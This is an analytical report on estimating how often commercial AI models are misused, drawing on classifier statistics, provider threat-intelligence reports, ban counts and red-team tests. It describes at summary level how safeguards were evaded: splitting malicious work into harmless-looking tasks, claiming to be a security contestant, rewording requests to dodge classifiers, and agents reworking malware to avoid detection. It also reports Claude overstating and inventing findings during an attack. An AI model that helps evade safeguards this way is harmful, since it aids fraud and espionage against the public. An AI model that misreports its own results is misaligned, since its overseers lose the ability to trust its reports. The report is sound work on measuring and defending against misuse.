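Even a perfect classifier cannot find misuse that is missing from the sample. If a fraction p of conversations involves a given misuse, the chance of drawing n conversations with no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So a provider that finds nothing in n conversations can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n.

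For a million conversations, the limit is three in a million. If the provider handles 100 million conversations a week, there could be up to 300 cases a week. If the classifier catches only 80% of cases, the limit rises to 375 cases a week.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same rule in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, noting that an event with a true rate of 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 samples. But one appearance may not be enough to reveal a new problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) searched about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for new kinds of model misbehaviour and assumed they would notice any kind that occurred at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those with a rate above about 0.003%, almost seven times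 the 3/n limit for that sample size. They add that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million.

Zero flags are weaker evidence of a low rate than zero cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that monitored agents handling transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. In one batch the judge flagged nothing, and the Rogan-Gladen correction failed. Without independent human labels, a flag rate of zero sets no upper limit on the true rate, because the judge may be unable to detect the failures that are occurring.

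### Where to spend human review

The most direct remedy is to have people read a random sample of conversations and label the misuse. If their labels are right, the share they label as misuse is an unbiased estimate of how common it is, but they spend most of their time reading harmless conversations. In the fraud example, 11,000 random conversations would contain only five or six cases.

The provider can get a more precise estimate from the same reviewing effort by oversampling flagged conversations. Suppose reviewers read a random 1,000 of the 5,400 flagged conversations and a random 10,000 of the unflagged ones. They should find about 74 cases in the flagged group and one in the unflagged group. To reweight the results, the provider multiplies each group's count by the number of conversations each reviewed one represents, about 5.4 for the flagged group and 99 for the unflagged, which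 gives roughly 400 + 100 = 500 cases per million. The standard error is about half that of a purely random sample of 11,000 conversations.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from fraud that the classifier missed. If reviewers happened to find three unflagged cases instead of one, the estimate would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. A provider that checks only flagged conversations can measure the classifier's precision but not how much fraud it misses. Williams and colleagues propose this kind of sampling for catching very rare failures in future versions of their own method.

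Prediction-powered inference starts with the human labels and uses the classifier to adjust for an unlucky sample. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for a refined version, PPI++, which in words is

estimate = human-labelled rate + λ × (flag rate in all conversations − flag rate in the labelled ones)

Suppose reviewers label 20,000 random conversations and find 12 cases of fraud, or 0.06%. The classifier flags 0.58% of these conversations but only 0.54% of the full million, so the labelled sample probably contains slightly too much fraud. The provider adjusts for this using a number λ, which sets the size of the adjustment and is chosen to make the estimate as stable as possible. If only 7% of the classifier's flags are correct, the best λ is about 0.07, and the estimate drops to 0.057%. This improves accuracy about as much as labelling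 another 1,200 conversations would. If the classifier's specificity were 99.99%, the adjustment would cut the variance by more than 60%.

Fiedler found in simulations that PPI++ performs better than the Rogan-Gladen correction when the classifier is poor. But Lee and colleagues show that PPI++ can become biased when the labelled conversations differ from the ones the provider wants to measure. The Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid if the two sets differ only in their share of misuse, because sensitivity and specificity do not depend on that share.

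This matters when a provider measures error rates on conversations from outside its own traffic, as OpenAI did with WildChat. If WildChat's harmless conversations are easier to classify than ordinary traffic, the specificity measured there will be too high, and either method could give a wrong estimate.

Comparisons over time are also risky. A provider checking whether misuse fell after it released a new model might apply the classifier's old error rates to both periods. Fiedler tested this shortcut on exam answers from two small models. On biology questions, one AI judge had a J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using the same error rates for both models could make the better one look worse, with a confidence interval that seemed to support the wrong ranking. A provider needs new labels for each model to tell a change in misuse from a change in the classifier's accuracy.

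### Errors that the formulas leave in

All of these methods assume the human labels are correct, but reviewers may disagree about what counts as misuse. One might label a debt collector's threatening letter as fraud, while another might consider it aggressive but legal. If reviewers disagree about even one harmless conversation in 200, the disagreement is as large as the whole false-alarm rate in the fraud example. Collecting more labels reduces random error, but it doesn't resolve where to draw the line between misuse and acceptable use.

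Reviewers also cannot see intent that the text does not reveal. The hacker who told Gemini he was taking part in a security contest would look like a real contestant to a human reader too. If reviewers label his conversation harmless, it also counts as harmless when sensitivity is measured. A measured sensitivity of 80% therefore means 80% of the misuse that reviewers could recognise, and the corrected prevalence leaves out the misuse they could not.

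Some misuse, such as the spam network that Tamkin and colleagues found, can't be seen in any single conversation. Even a perfect reader of individual conversations would report a rate of zero for it. The provider has to label accounts or whole operations instead, and measure sensitivity in the same unit. *Catching One in Five* warns against its own rough correction because it combines a judge's sensitivity measured on patterns of failure with a flag rate measured on single turns of conversation.

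Users also adapt to the classifier. Suppose fraudsters learn which phrases trigger it and reword their requests, so that its sensitivity falls from 80% to 40%. If the provider still assumes 80%, the corrected estimate falls from 0.05% to 0.025% even though the true rate of fraud hasn't changed. Fresh labels would reveal the drop in sensitivity only if reviewers could recognise the reworded requests as fraud.

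### Rates that providers have published

Social media companies set the precedent for publishing such rates. In 2018, Facebook began estimating how many of every 10,000 content views were of material that broke its rules, and YouTube introduced a similar measure in 2021. Both have people review random samples. Counting views gives more weight to a post that millions see than to one that nobody opens. View counts work less well for a chatbot, because the victim of a fraud usually doesn't see the conversation where the scammer prepared it.

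AI companies still publish many counts without a denominator. Anthropic, for example, reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for its referral count.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates for users in distress, not for misuse. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, while 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It also found explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent among 0.15% of weekly users. The figure for messages, 0.05%, also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts, so the two are not directly comparable.

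OpenAI detected these conversations using written taxonomies, which outside clinicians reviewed. It does not report the detection's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected the rates for false alarms. Clinicians rated more than 1,800 model responses and agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, but they were judging whether the responses were good, not whether the users were in distress. OpenAI warns that a highly accurate test for a rare condition can still flag more healthy people than sick ones, and that its estimates may change materially.

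Counting users instead of messages makes false alarms more serious. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and a single flag is enough to count a user. Someone who sends 50 harmless messages a week then has a 0.5% chance of being counted, about seven times the rate that OpenAI reported for psychosis and mania. A useful estimate for users therefore needs a far more specific classifier or a rule that requires several signs before counting someone.

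In July 2026, Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published rates that come closer to misuse. They had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the last response in each sampled ChatGPT conversation for disallowed content. The following rates are per 100,000 responses:

| Category | GPT-5, Aug–Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1, Nov–Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2, Dec 2025–Jan 2026 | GPT-5.4, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
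| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

The two "wrongdoing" categories count only responses in which the model complied with a request about illegal or violent conduct, so refused attempts do not appear. The fall in non-violent wrongdoing from 31.0 to 11.4 could mean that fewer people asked for such help, or that newer models refused more of these requests. Rates also varied a good deal while a single model was in use, and for the typical category this variation was larger than the variation from one model to the next.

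Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated for its safety reports, but they report the raw output without a Rogan-Gladen correction. The low rates show that the graders raise few false alarms. A grader that flags 15.9 of every 100,000 responses can wrongly flag at most about 16 of every 100,000 harmless ones, so its specificity is at least 99.98%. Even so, all of those flags could in principle be false. Or, if the grader catches only half of the true cases, the real rate could be as high as 32 per 100,000.

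These figures are the closest thing to a published misuse rate for ChatGPT, but they cover only part of its use. The sample excludes business and API traffic, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who opted out of letting OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also tracked 20 categories, none of which is specifically for hacking or biological weapons.

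## Threat-intelligence reports and counts of banned accounts

OpenAI's published rates have no category for hacking or weapons, and most of what outsiders know about how people use commercial models for these purposes comes from threat-intelligence reports. An investigator who reads an operator's whole history can often find out who the targets were and what the operator took from them. But investigators choose which operations to pursue and which to publish, so the number of published cases can't be used to estimate the number of offenders. Counts of banned accounts cover far more offenders but include almost no information about what any of them did.

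### From first signal to published case

Some investigations begin with an automated flag. In May 2026, a safety classifier at Anthropic blocked every exchange connected with a request for help with a grant application, which proposed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators looked further because the application mentioned a military research institute, and they found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service.

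Other leads come from outside the AI companies. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks the Russian mercenary company, tipped off Anthropic about a Russian-speaking operator who produced daily propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. A lead from Meta started the inquiry into "No Bell", a case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In that case a ChatGPT user, probably in Russia, wrote articles on African politics that appeared under the name of an academic who seems not to exist. Public evidence can also expose an operation. About 70 news sites that looked independent ran almost identical stories within three minutes of each other, and Anthropic traced them to a French advertising agency.

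Investigators never see misuse that triggers no classifier and that nobody outside the company notices. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of surveillance malware, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the developer split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Someone who splits the work this way from the start gives the classifiers much less to detect. Tips are also biased toward activity that the source can observe. Meta can pass on what it learns about fake Facebook pages, but not about a fraud run by telephone.

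The investigators then read the account's activity, if a record of it exists. The scientists' platform hid what its users asked by using a service with zero data retention, under which nobody keeps the prompts and responses. Even a full record may be ambiguous, since a meaningful share of the threat activity that Nimmo and colleagues see consists of dual-use requests. They look for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single requests, and patterns are easier to find in an account used every day than in one used for a single question.

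Offenders often reveal who they are. Three Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers to hide their location from Anthropic, but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in their chats. A worker in a Cambodian scam centre asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". More careful people stay anonymous. Anthropic could not tie the author of a Chinese anti-torpedo weapon proposal to an organisation, and Nimmo and colleagues declined to attribute a group of Korean-speaking malware developers to North Korea, although its activity overlapped with a campaign that the security firm Trellix had described. The reports still included both cases, but they probably overrepresent careless offenders.

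A ban cuts off accounts but may not stop the operation behind them. The scientists' platform regained access to Claude within days. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on local models, so banning the consultant did not stop it.

The last and largest cut in the number of cases comes when the company chooses what to publish. This is why Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse". The report covers a few dozen operations from a period in which the company banned millions of accounts. OpenAI reported just over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Companies are unlikely to select a routine fraud that resembles last year's, so successive reports can show escalation even when ordinary misuse stays the same.

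### What single cases can establish

The espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 ("Generative Threat Group") targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, and spent several days working out how the product was built. It took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It also broke into a North African government authority and took more than 300,000 national identity records.

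AI agents did much of the routine work. They checked whether security products recognised the group's malware and reworked it whenever one did. People mainly refined these workflows and chose the targets. Anthropic concludes that AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, who could once slow attackers down by learning to recognise their tools. It says that attackers can now, "at least in theory", adapt faster than defenders can respond.

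This is strong evidence that a capable group has used a commercial model throughout a real espionage campaign, and it identifies the kind of technology the group wanted. Outside sources support part of it. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July 2026, and Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. But Midnight Blizzard was breaking into government networks years before such models existed, so the case cannot show how much of the stolen material the group would have obtained without Claude. It also cannot show how many other groups work in the same way, and it would add very little to a count of banned accounts.

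OpenAI's February report describes "Date Bait", a scam very likely run from Cambodia that targeted Indonesian men. Social media ads led the men to a chatbot posing as a dating service's receptionist. Scammers then used ChatGPT to write and translate Telegram messages that pressed the men to pay for a series of invented "missions", and blocked them once they had paid as much as they could. The scammers also had ChatGPT write daily reports listing each target, the staff assigned to him and the "kill", an estimate of how much a final demand could extract. A survey of victims would not have uncovered these reports.

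The scale of the fraud is much less certain. OpenAI introduces the network as "likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month", but later writes that the scammers' own inputs suggest hundreds of *targets* at a time and thousands of dollars a day, and that it could verify neither figure. OpenAI also gives one demand for 20.5 million rupiah as $12,000, but at the exchange rates of the time it came to about $1,200.

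Investigators of influence operations can search public platforms for text that a user generated and see how widely it spread. For example, a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Telegram channel, generated seven posts from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each from a different account. The most viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Because all the posts came from the same prompt, OpenAI attributes the difference to the accounts' followings rather than to the use of AI. Six posts are a small sample, but a count of propaganda messages in usage logs would have missed this difference in views.

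OpenAI and Anthropic rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages but reached only Category Two, because few real people reacted to them. The radio propaganda in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a station broadcast it every day. The scale measures how far content travels, so an operation could rank high without changing anyone's mind.

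The two campaigns in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) did even worse. Their operators, who were probably in China, posed as ordinary Americans and either blamed data centres for rising electricity bills or mocked US tariffs. OpenAI put the activity in Category One. Ratings are low partly because AI providers see operations while people are still preparing them. Anthropic stopped several before they had time to find an audience.

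### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compared

The three companies that publish most of this material see different things, and part of the disagreement between their conclusions comes from that.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Hacking, scams, covert influence, surveillance | The same areas plus weapons, biology and the copying of its models | Mainly state-backed hackers, criminals and the market for illicit AI tools |
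| Main evidence | Prompts and outputs, matched with posts found online | Prompts, outputs and the actions of coding agents | Activity on Gemini, plus malware found elsewhere |
| Claims about uplift | In 2025, faster work but no new capabilities | Judged by speed, scale and depth; in 2026, much cheaper attacks | Productivity gains at first; in late 2025, malware that queries a model |
| Outside support | Leads from Meta, overlap with security firms' reports | Microsoft's findings on GTG-20006, tips from researchers | Other investigators' reports on some of the same malware |

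Google can corroborate its findings more easily because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for clients, so its analysts can find AI in attacks that didn't involve Gemini. For example, one malicious program in Google Threat Intelligence Group's November 2025 report queried a Chinese open-weight model, and Ukraine's computer emergency team had already described the same program. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on their own logs and often have only the user's account of what happened next.

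In October 2025, Nimmo and colleagues found "no evidence of new tactics" in the hacking cases they had disrupted, and no sign that OpenAI's models had given anyone novel offensive capabilities. The offenders were fitting AI into work they already did, which OpenAI called "old playbooks" when it announced the report. Less than a year later, Anthropic described attacks in which AI agents had done most of the work. In one, an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters used AI agents for nearly everything, breaking into a software company and using that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. In another, a French-speaking activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations, broke into at least 14, and built a search engine for looking up supporters of a political movement by name.

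These conclusions conflict less than they seem to. Nimmo and colleagues were writing about novelty, and Anthropic agrees with them on that point. None of the hacking operations in its September 2026 report relied on an entirely new technique. In Anthropic's view, the change was that one person could now run several attacks at once that would previously have required a team. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) summarizes this under the heading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

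The 2025 and 2026 reports come from different companies and cover different products. In the Russian-language malware case that Nimmo and colleagues described, people asked ChatGPT for pieces of code and ran them elsewhere. Many of Anthropic's offenders used Claude Code, which can run commands itself. Nobody has published two comparable surveys of the same product a year apart, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from bolder offenders, better tools or differences in what each company can observe. There is still good evidence that some attackers now delegate most of an operation to AI, because Anthropic describes several unconnected groups with different aims doing so.

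Anthropic distinguishes how independently the AI acted from how much harm was done. Agents make an operation faster and cheaper, but a person directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins in its report. A safety team that ranked cases by the AI's independence would rank some of the worst ones too low.

### The November 2025 espionage campaign and its critics

In November 2025 Anthropic reported the first widely publicised case of an AI-run attack, which was also the most disputed. It attributed the campaign to the Chinese state and calls the group behind it GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points.

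Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. Other security researchers objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces (such as network addresses) that let defenders recognise an intruder. Without them, outsiders could not check the attribution or search their own systems for the same group.

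Anthropic had conceded in the original report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have login details that did not work. It called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Its later publications answer some of the other objections. The September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise for several operations. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), also from Anthropic, accepts that GTG-1002's techniques were unremarkable. The group used 30 techniques from the standard industry catalogue, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk offenders. The paper argues that the group stood out because of the software it had built around Claude, which let the model chain the steps together and decide what to do next.

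This is a reasonable reply to the charge that there was nothing new in the attack, but it gives outsiders no more evidence about the attack. The estimate of 80 to 90% also depends on how work is counted. If an agent issues a thousand commands and a person makes five decisions, the AI has done over 99% of the work when each command and decision counts equally, but the five decisions may have determined who became a victim.

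### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues also made the most systematic attempt so far to turn investigated cases into statistics. They studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber-related violations in the year to March 2026, leaving out those with too little detail. They summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, from early research on a target to the final damage. This gave 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

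Most of these 832 people used Claude to prepare attacks, and 574 (69%) used it to develop capabilities, which usually meant writing malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. About 80% misused Claude Code.

Each account also received an AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, from 0 to 100. It has three parts:

risk score = threat posed by the actor + contribution of the model + observed or potential impact

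Security analysts traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero in any of them makes the overall risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them because they want to catch dangerous behaviour before it harms anyone. For example, a hypothetical offender has clear malicious intent and has built working malware with Claude, but has not used it on anyone. If each factor counts for a third of the score and he gets 90%, 90% and zero, multiplying gives a risk of zero and adding gives 60 out of 100. The 60 is more useful to a team deciding which accounts to watch, but it would mislead someone estimating damage. Guru and colleagues warn that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

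The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues call lateral movement the best single marker of a high-risk actor. Part of the difference may be built into the score, since work inside a victim's network is likely to raise both the model's contribution and the impact. In another test, they avoided a similar circularity by removing technical skill from the score. Skill correlated only weakly with what remained (r = 0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation.

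Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI-enabled attackers are becoming more numerous and more dangerous, but concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

How much better would detection have to be to explain the whole rise? In the first half there were about 0.50 higher-risk accounts for every low-risk one in the data, and in the second half about 1.28. That ratio depends on two things:

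ratio in the data = ratio among all offenders × (chance that a higher-risk account enters the data ÷ chance that a low-risk one does)

If the offenders did not change, the last factor must have become about 2.5 times as large. Suppose there were 1,000 low-risk and 250 higher-risk offenders in each half, and that Anthropic documented 10% of the low-risk ones in both halves. To get the published percentages, it would have had to document 20% of the higher-risk offenders in the first half and 51% in the second. That is a large improvement for six months, but it is possible because Anthropic was building new detection tools throughout the year.

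Selecting well-documented accounts could have the same effect. A coding agent leaves a long record of commands that an analyst can match to the catalogue, while two chatbot questions about malware leave very little. As more offenders moved to agents, more of the serious cases would have had enough detail to be included. This selection may partly explain the high share of Claude Code users in the study.

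The rise may also look bigger than the underlying change, because it counts accounts whose scores passed a threshold. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten points, a six-point increase in the average would move the share from 33.5% to 56.1%. The techniques changed modestly. The median account used 16 in both halves. Searching a compromised system for user accounts became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2%, while developing capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%.

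These shifts all point towards more work inside victims' networks, as one would expect if the rise were real, and they fit the operations that Anthropic described in September. But they come from the same filtered accounts. The study supports the view that the offenders Anthropic documents are using Claude in more dangerous ways, but it cannot support the claim that their number is growing, because Guru and colleagues do not report how many accounts Anthropic investigated in each half or how many people were using Claude.

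Future comparisons will be even harder because Anthropic has used the results to retune its classifiers towards the highest-risk behaviour. The next study should therefore include more of that behaviour even if offenders don't change what they do.

Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual survey that many security teams rely on, includes some of the figures. Anthropic supplied them as Verizon's partner, so a result that appears in both places counts as one piece of evidence.

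### Bans and child-safety reports

Bans are the broadest count that providers publish. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as the company had banned in the half-year before. Its earlier figures, for late 2024 and early 2025, show no steady trend:

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
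|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Misuse is very unlikely to have fallen by a third in early 2025 and then grown sixteenfold within a year. The number of bans depends on how many people use Claude, how many of them break the rules, which rules Anthropic enforces and how hard it looks for violations. Anthropic does not give separate figures for any of these. In August 2025 its explanation of bans mentioned only the Usage Policy, which covers harmful uses. Since January 2026 it has also listed the terms of service and the policy on supported regions, so the total includes people whose only violation may be living in an unsupported country.

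One offender can also account for thousands of bans. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese AI developers of illicit distillation, the secret, large-scale collection of a model's answers to train another model. It found Alibaba using a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot, another of the seven, used a network of 5,380. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved its traffic to a second pool. If a company loses 5,000 accounts, registers 5,000 more and loses those too, the total rises by 10,000 although there is still one offender. Strict enforcement can therefore raise the count by prompting offenders to register new accounts, which are later banned too.

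The appeals give a rough idea of how many bans were mistakes. The overturned share more than tripled in early 2026, either because a wider sweep caught more innocent people or because reviewers became more lenient. Overturned bans were still only 0.4% of the total, but this figure understates the error rate because about 96% of banned users never appealed. Many of those accounts probably belonged to automated networks whose operators had no reason to appeal, and others to people who opened a new account instead.

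Reports of child sexual abuse material have grown quickly too. In the United States, companies must report apparent cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes them on to the police. Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025, then 5,005 in the second half, and submitted 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026.

At first the company mentioned only hash-matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with fingerprints of known abuse images. From the second half of 2025 it also mentioned classifiers, which can recognise new material. It later switched from counting pieces of content to counting reports. Of the 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from hash-matching. These matches show that people uploaded known images to Claude, but they are not evidence that anybody used the model to create such material.

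OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page gives 126,597 child exploitation reports for the first half of 2026, about 69% more than a year earlier. The previous year's increase was far larger, but its size depends on whether one counts reports or pieces of content. According to Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* (2025), a digest of a WIRED article, OpenAI sent 947 reports about 3,252 pieces of content in the first half of 2024, and 75,027 reports about 74,559 pieces a year later. The number of reports grew 79-fold and the amount of content 23-fold.

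OpenAI says that it may file several reports about the same user or piece of content, and that its count includes follow-up reports. According to the WIRED article, an increase in reports can reflect changes in a platform's automated moderation or criteria rather than more abuse. Differences between companies also need not reflect differences in abuse. OpenAI sent about eight times as many reports as Anthropic in early 2026, but ChatGPT can generate images and Claude cannot, and OpenAI reports requests for abuse material as well as uploads.

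### Commercial motives

Providers have reasons to make misuse look worse than it is. A report that a model ran most of an espionage campaign advertises the model's abilities and shows regulators and investors that the provider is vigilant. Anthropic published its September 2026 report while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. WDBO (2026) pointed out that the report also came two days after an Anthropic researcher resigned over how AI companies, including Anthropic, were developing the technology.

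The choice of topics can also serve a company's interests. Anthropic lists distillation as one of seven areas of harm, alongside cyberattacks and biological misuse. It argues that copied models lack its safeguards, which is a valid safety concern, but distillation also helps its competitors. OpenAI's June 2026 report exposed foreign propaganda against data centres, which OpenAI needs, and false claims about how the company handles user data. OpenAI called the debate over data centres legitimate and found no sign that the propaganda had changed public opinion. The low impact rating makes the report more credible, since a company that wanted to discredit its critics would have had reason to exaggerate.

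Companies also have motives to keep the figures low, since publishing a case means admitting that safeguards failed, and they like to balance such admissions with good news. Nimmo and colleagues estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than for scams. This estimate probably misses more of the harmful use than of the helpful use, because someone who asks whether a message is a scam reveals the purpose of the request, while a scammer who asks for a translation does not. The true ratio is therefore probably lower.

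Enforcement also costs money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that the company told investors that customers who violated its rules had brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that tighter restrictions could slow its growth. The estimate covers everything those customers spent, including on permitted work, so it doesn't measure how much of Claude's use is harmful. A large customer in an unsupported country can also account for more of that revenue than thousands of petty fraudsters. Still, each time Anthropic widens its definition of a violation or looks harder for violators, it may be giving up paying customers.

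## Red-team tests, uplift trials and simulated deployment

Usage logs and threat reports describe what people have already done with a model. To learn what people could do with a new model before releasing it, a provider needs tests. Besides red-team tests, it can run an uplift trial, which compares people who have the model with people who do not. It can also use simulated deployment, which takes real conversations with an older model, has the new one write the next reply, and counts the bad replies. All three methods produce percentages that are easy to mistake for rates of misuse.

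### The part of expected harm that tests measure

Murray and colleagues' formula for yearly harm has a shorter form with three factors:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × severity

Tests help to estimate only the chance that an attempt, meaning any try by anyone, will succeed. Testers choose how many attempts to make, so that number can't be used to estimate how many criminals will try. Tests also can't measure severity, because they have no real victims.

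Suppose testers succeed in 20% of attacks on a little-used model and 2% of attacks on a popular one, and real attackers succeed at the same rates. If people make 1,000 attempts a year with the little-used model and a million with the popular one, the little-used model gives harmful help 200 times and the popular model 20,000 times, although attacks on the popular model succeeded a tenth as often in the test.

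The chance of success also depends on several conditions. The model has to answer, the answer has to be right, the person has to be able to act on it, and any defences have to fail. Most red-team tests stop at the model's answer. A laboratory trial continues until the person has done the work or run out of time. A test on a simulated computer network adds defences but may leave out the person.

### Why an attack success rate is not a misuse rate

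Red-team testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that a judge (a person or another model) counts as successful. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of a probability. Which probability it estimates depends on what counts as success, which harmful requests the attacker might make, and what resources and information the attacker has. If testers take their requests from a ready-made list, the rate would describe real offenders only if they made the same requests in the same proportions.

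The way testers count successes can affect a reported success rate more than the choice of model does. Some testers allow one try per request, while others count a request as a success if any of many tries works. If each try independently has a 5% chance of working, at least one of 50 tries will work 92% of the time, so the same model could have a published success rate of 5% or 92%. Chouldechova and colleagues compare such mismatches to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and another by three-year survival.

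A success rate is more informative when the requests, the judge and the counting rule stay the same. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests for cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards against hacking. The older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is good evidence that Astra is harder to misuse in the ways OpenAI tested. The 8.5% is a share of test requests and doesn't measure how many of Astra's users get help with hacking. If Astra attracted five times as many attempts as Sol, the number of successes could rise slightly.

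Williams and colleagues publish test results for GPT-5.4 alongside rates from real use. The test, called Challenging Prompts, consists of real ChatGPT prompts that had led models to misbehave.

| Category | Bad responses in the test | Bad responses in real use, per 100,000 | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
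| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

"Violence" here means disallowed depictions of graphic violence or injury. About one in six test prompts produced such a response, compared with one in 7,300 responses in real use. The rates differ because OpenAI chose test prompts that tend to produce disallowed responses, while most real conversations have nothing to do with violence.

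The last column shows why dividing by a constant can't convert one rate into the other. Williams and colleagues instead fitted a curve for each category to the test rates and real rates of three earlier models, then used it to predict the real rate for GPT-5.4. The prediction was close for violence, at 12.1 per 100,000 compared with an actual rate of 13.7. It was far too low for non-violent wrongdoing, at 0.7 compared with 11.4. GPT-5.4 had a perfect score on that part of the test, but people were still getting its help with illegal acts in real use.

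Test results can even move in the opposite direction from real-world rates. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on test prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000. In 13 cases, a real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the test got the direction right in seven. Three of the six misses concerned extremism, where the test could not show a change because every model scored zero. In the other three, the test may have been right about the model, since the real rate also depends on what users ask.

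### Why tests can overstate or understate the danger

Testers can usually get more help from a model than most offenders could, because they know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one. In Zhang, Knight and colleagues' *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners worked on hard biology problems with access to leading models, and the models alone often scored higher than the beginners using them. Testing only the models would have overstated what the beginners could get out of them.

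Testers also often switch off a model's safeguards. This is sensible for measuring what someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing its safeguards, but it overstates what an ordinary customer can obtain. Lenient grading inflates the estimate further, since a judge that counts every answer except a refusal as a success will include answers that are wrong or too vague to use.

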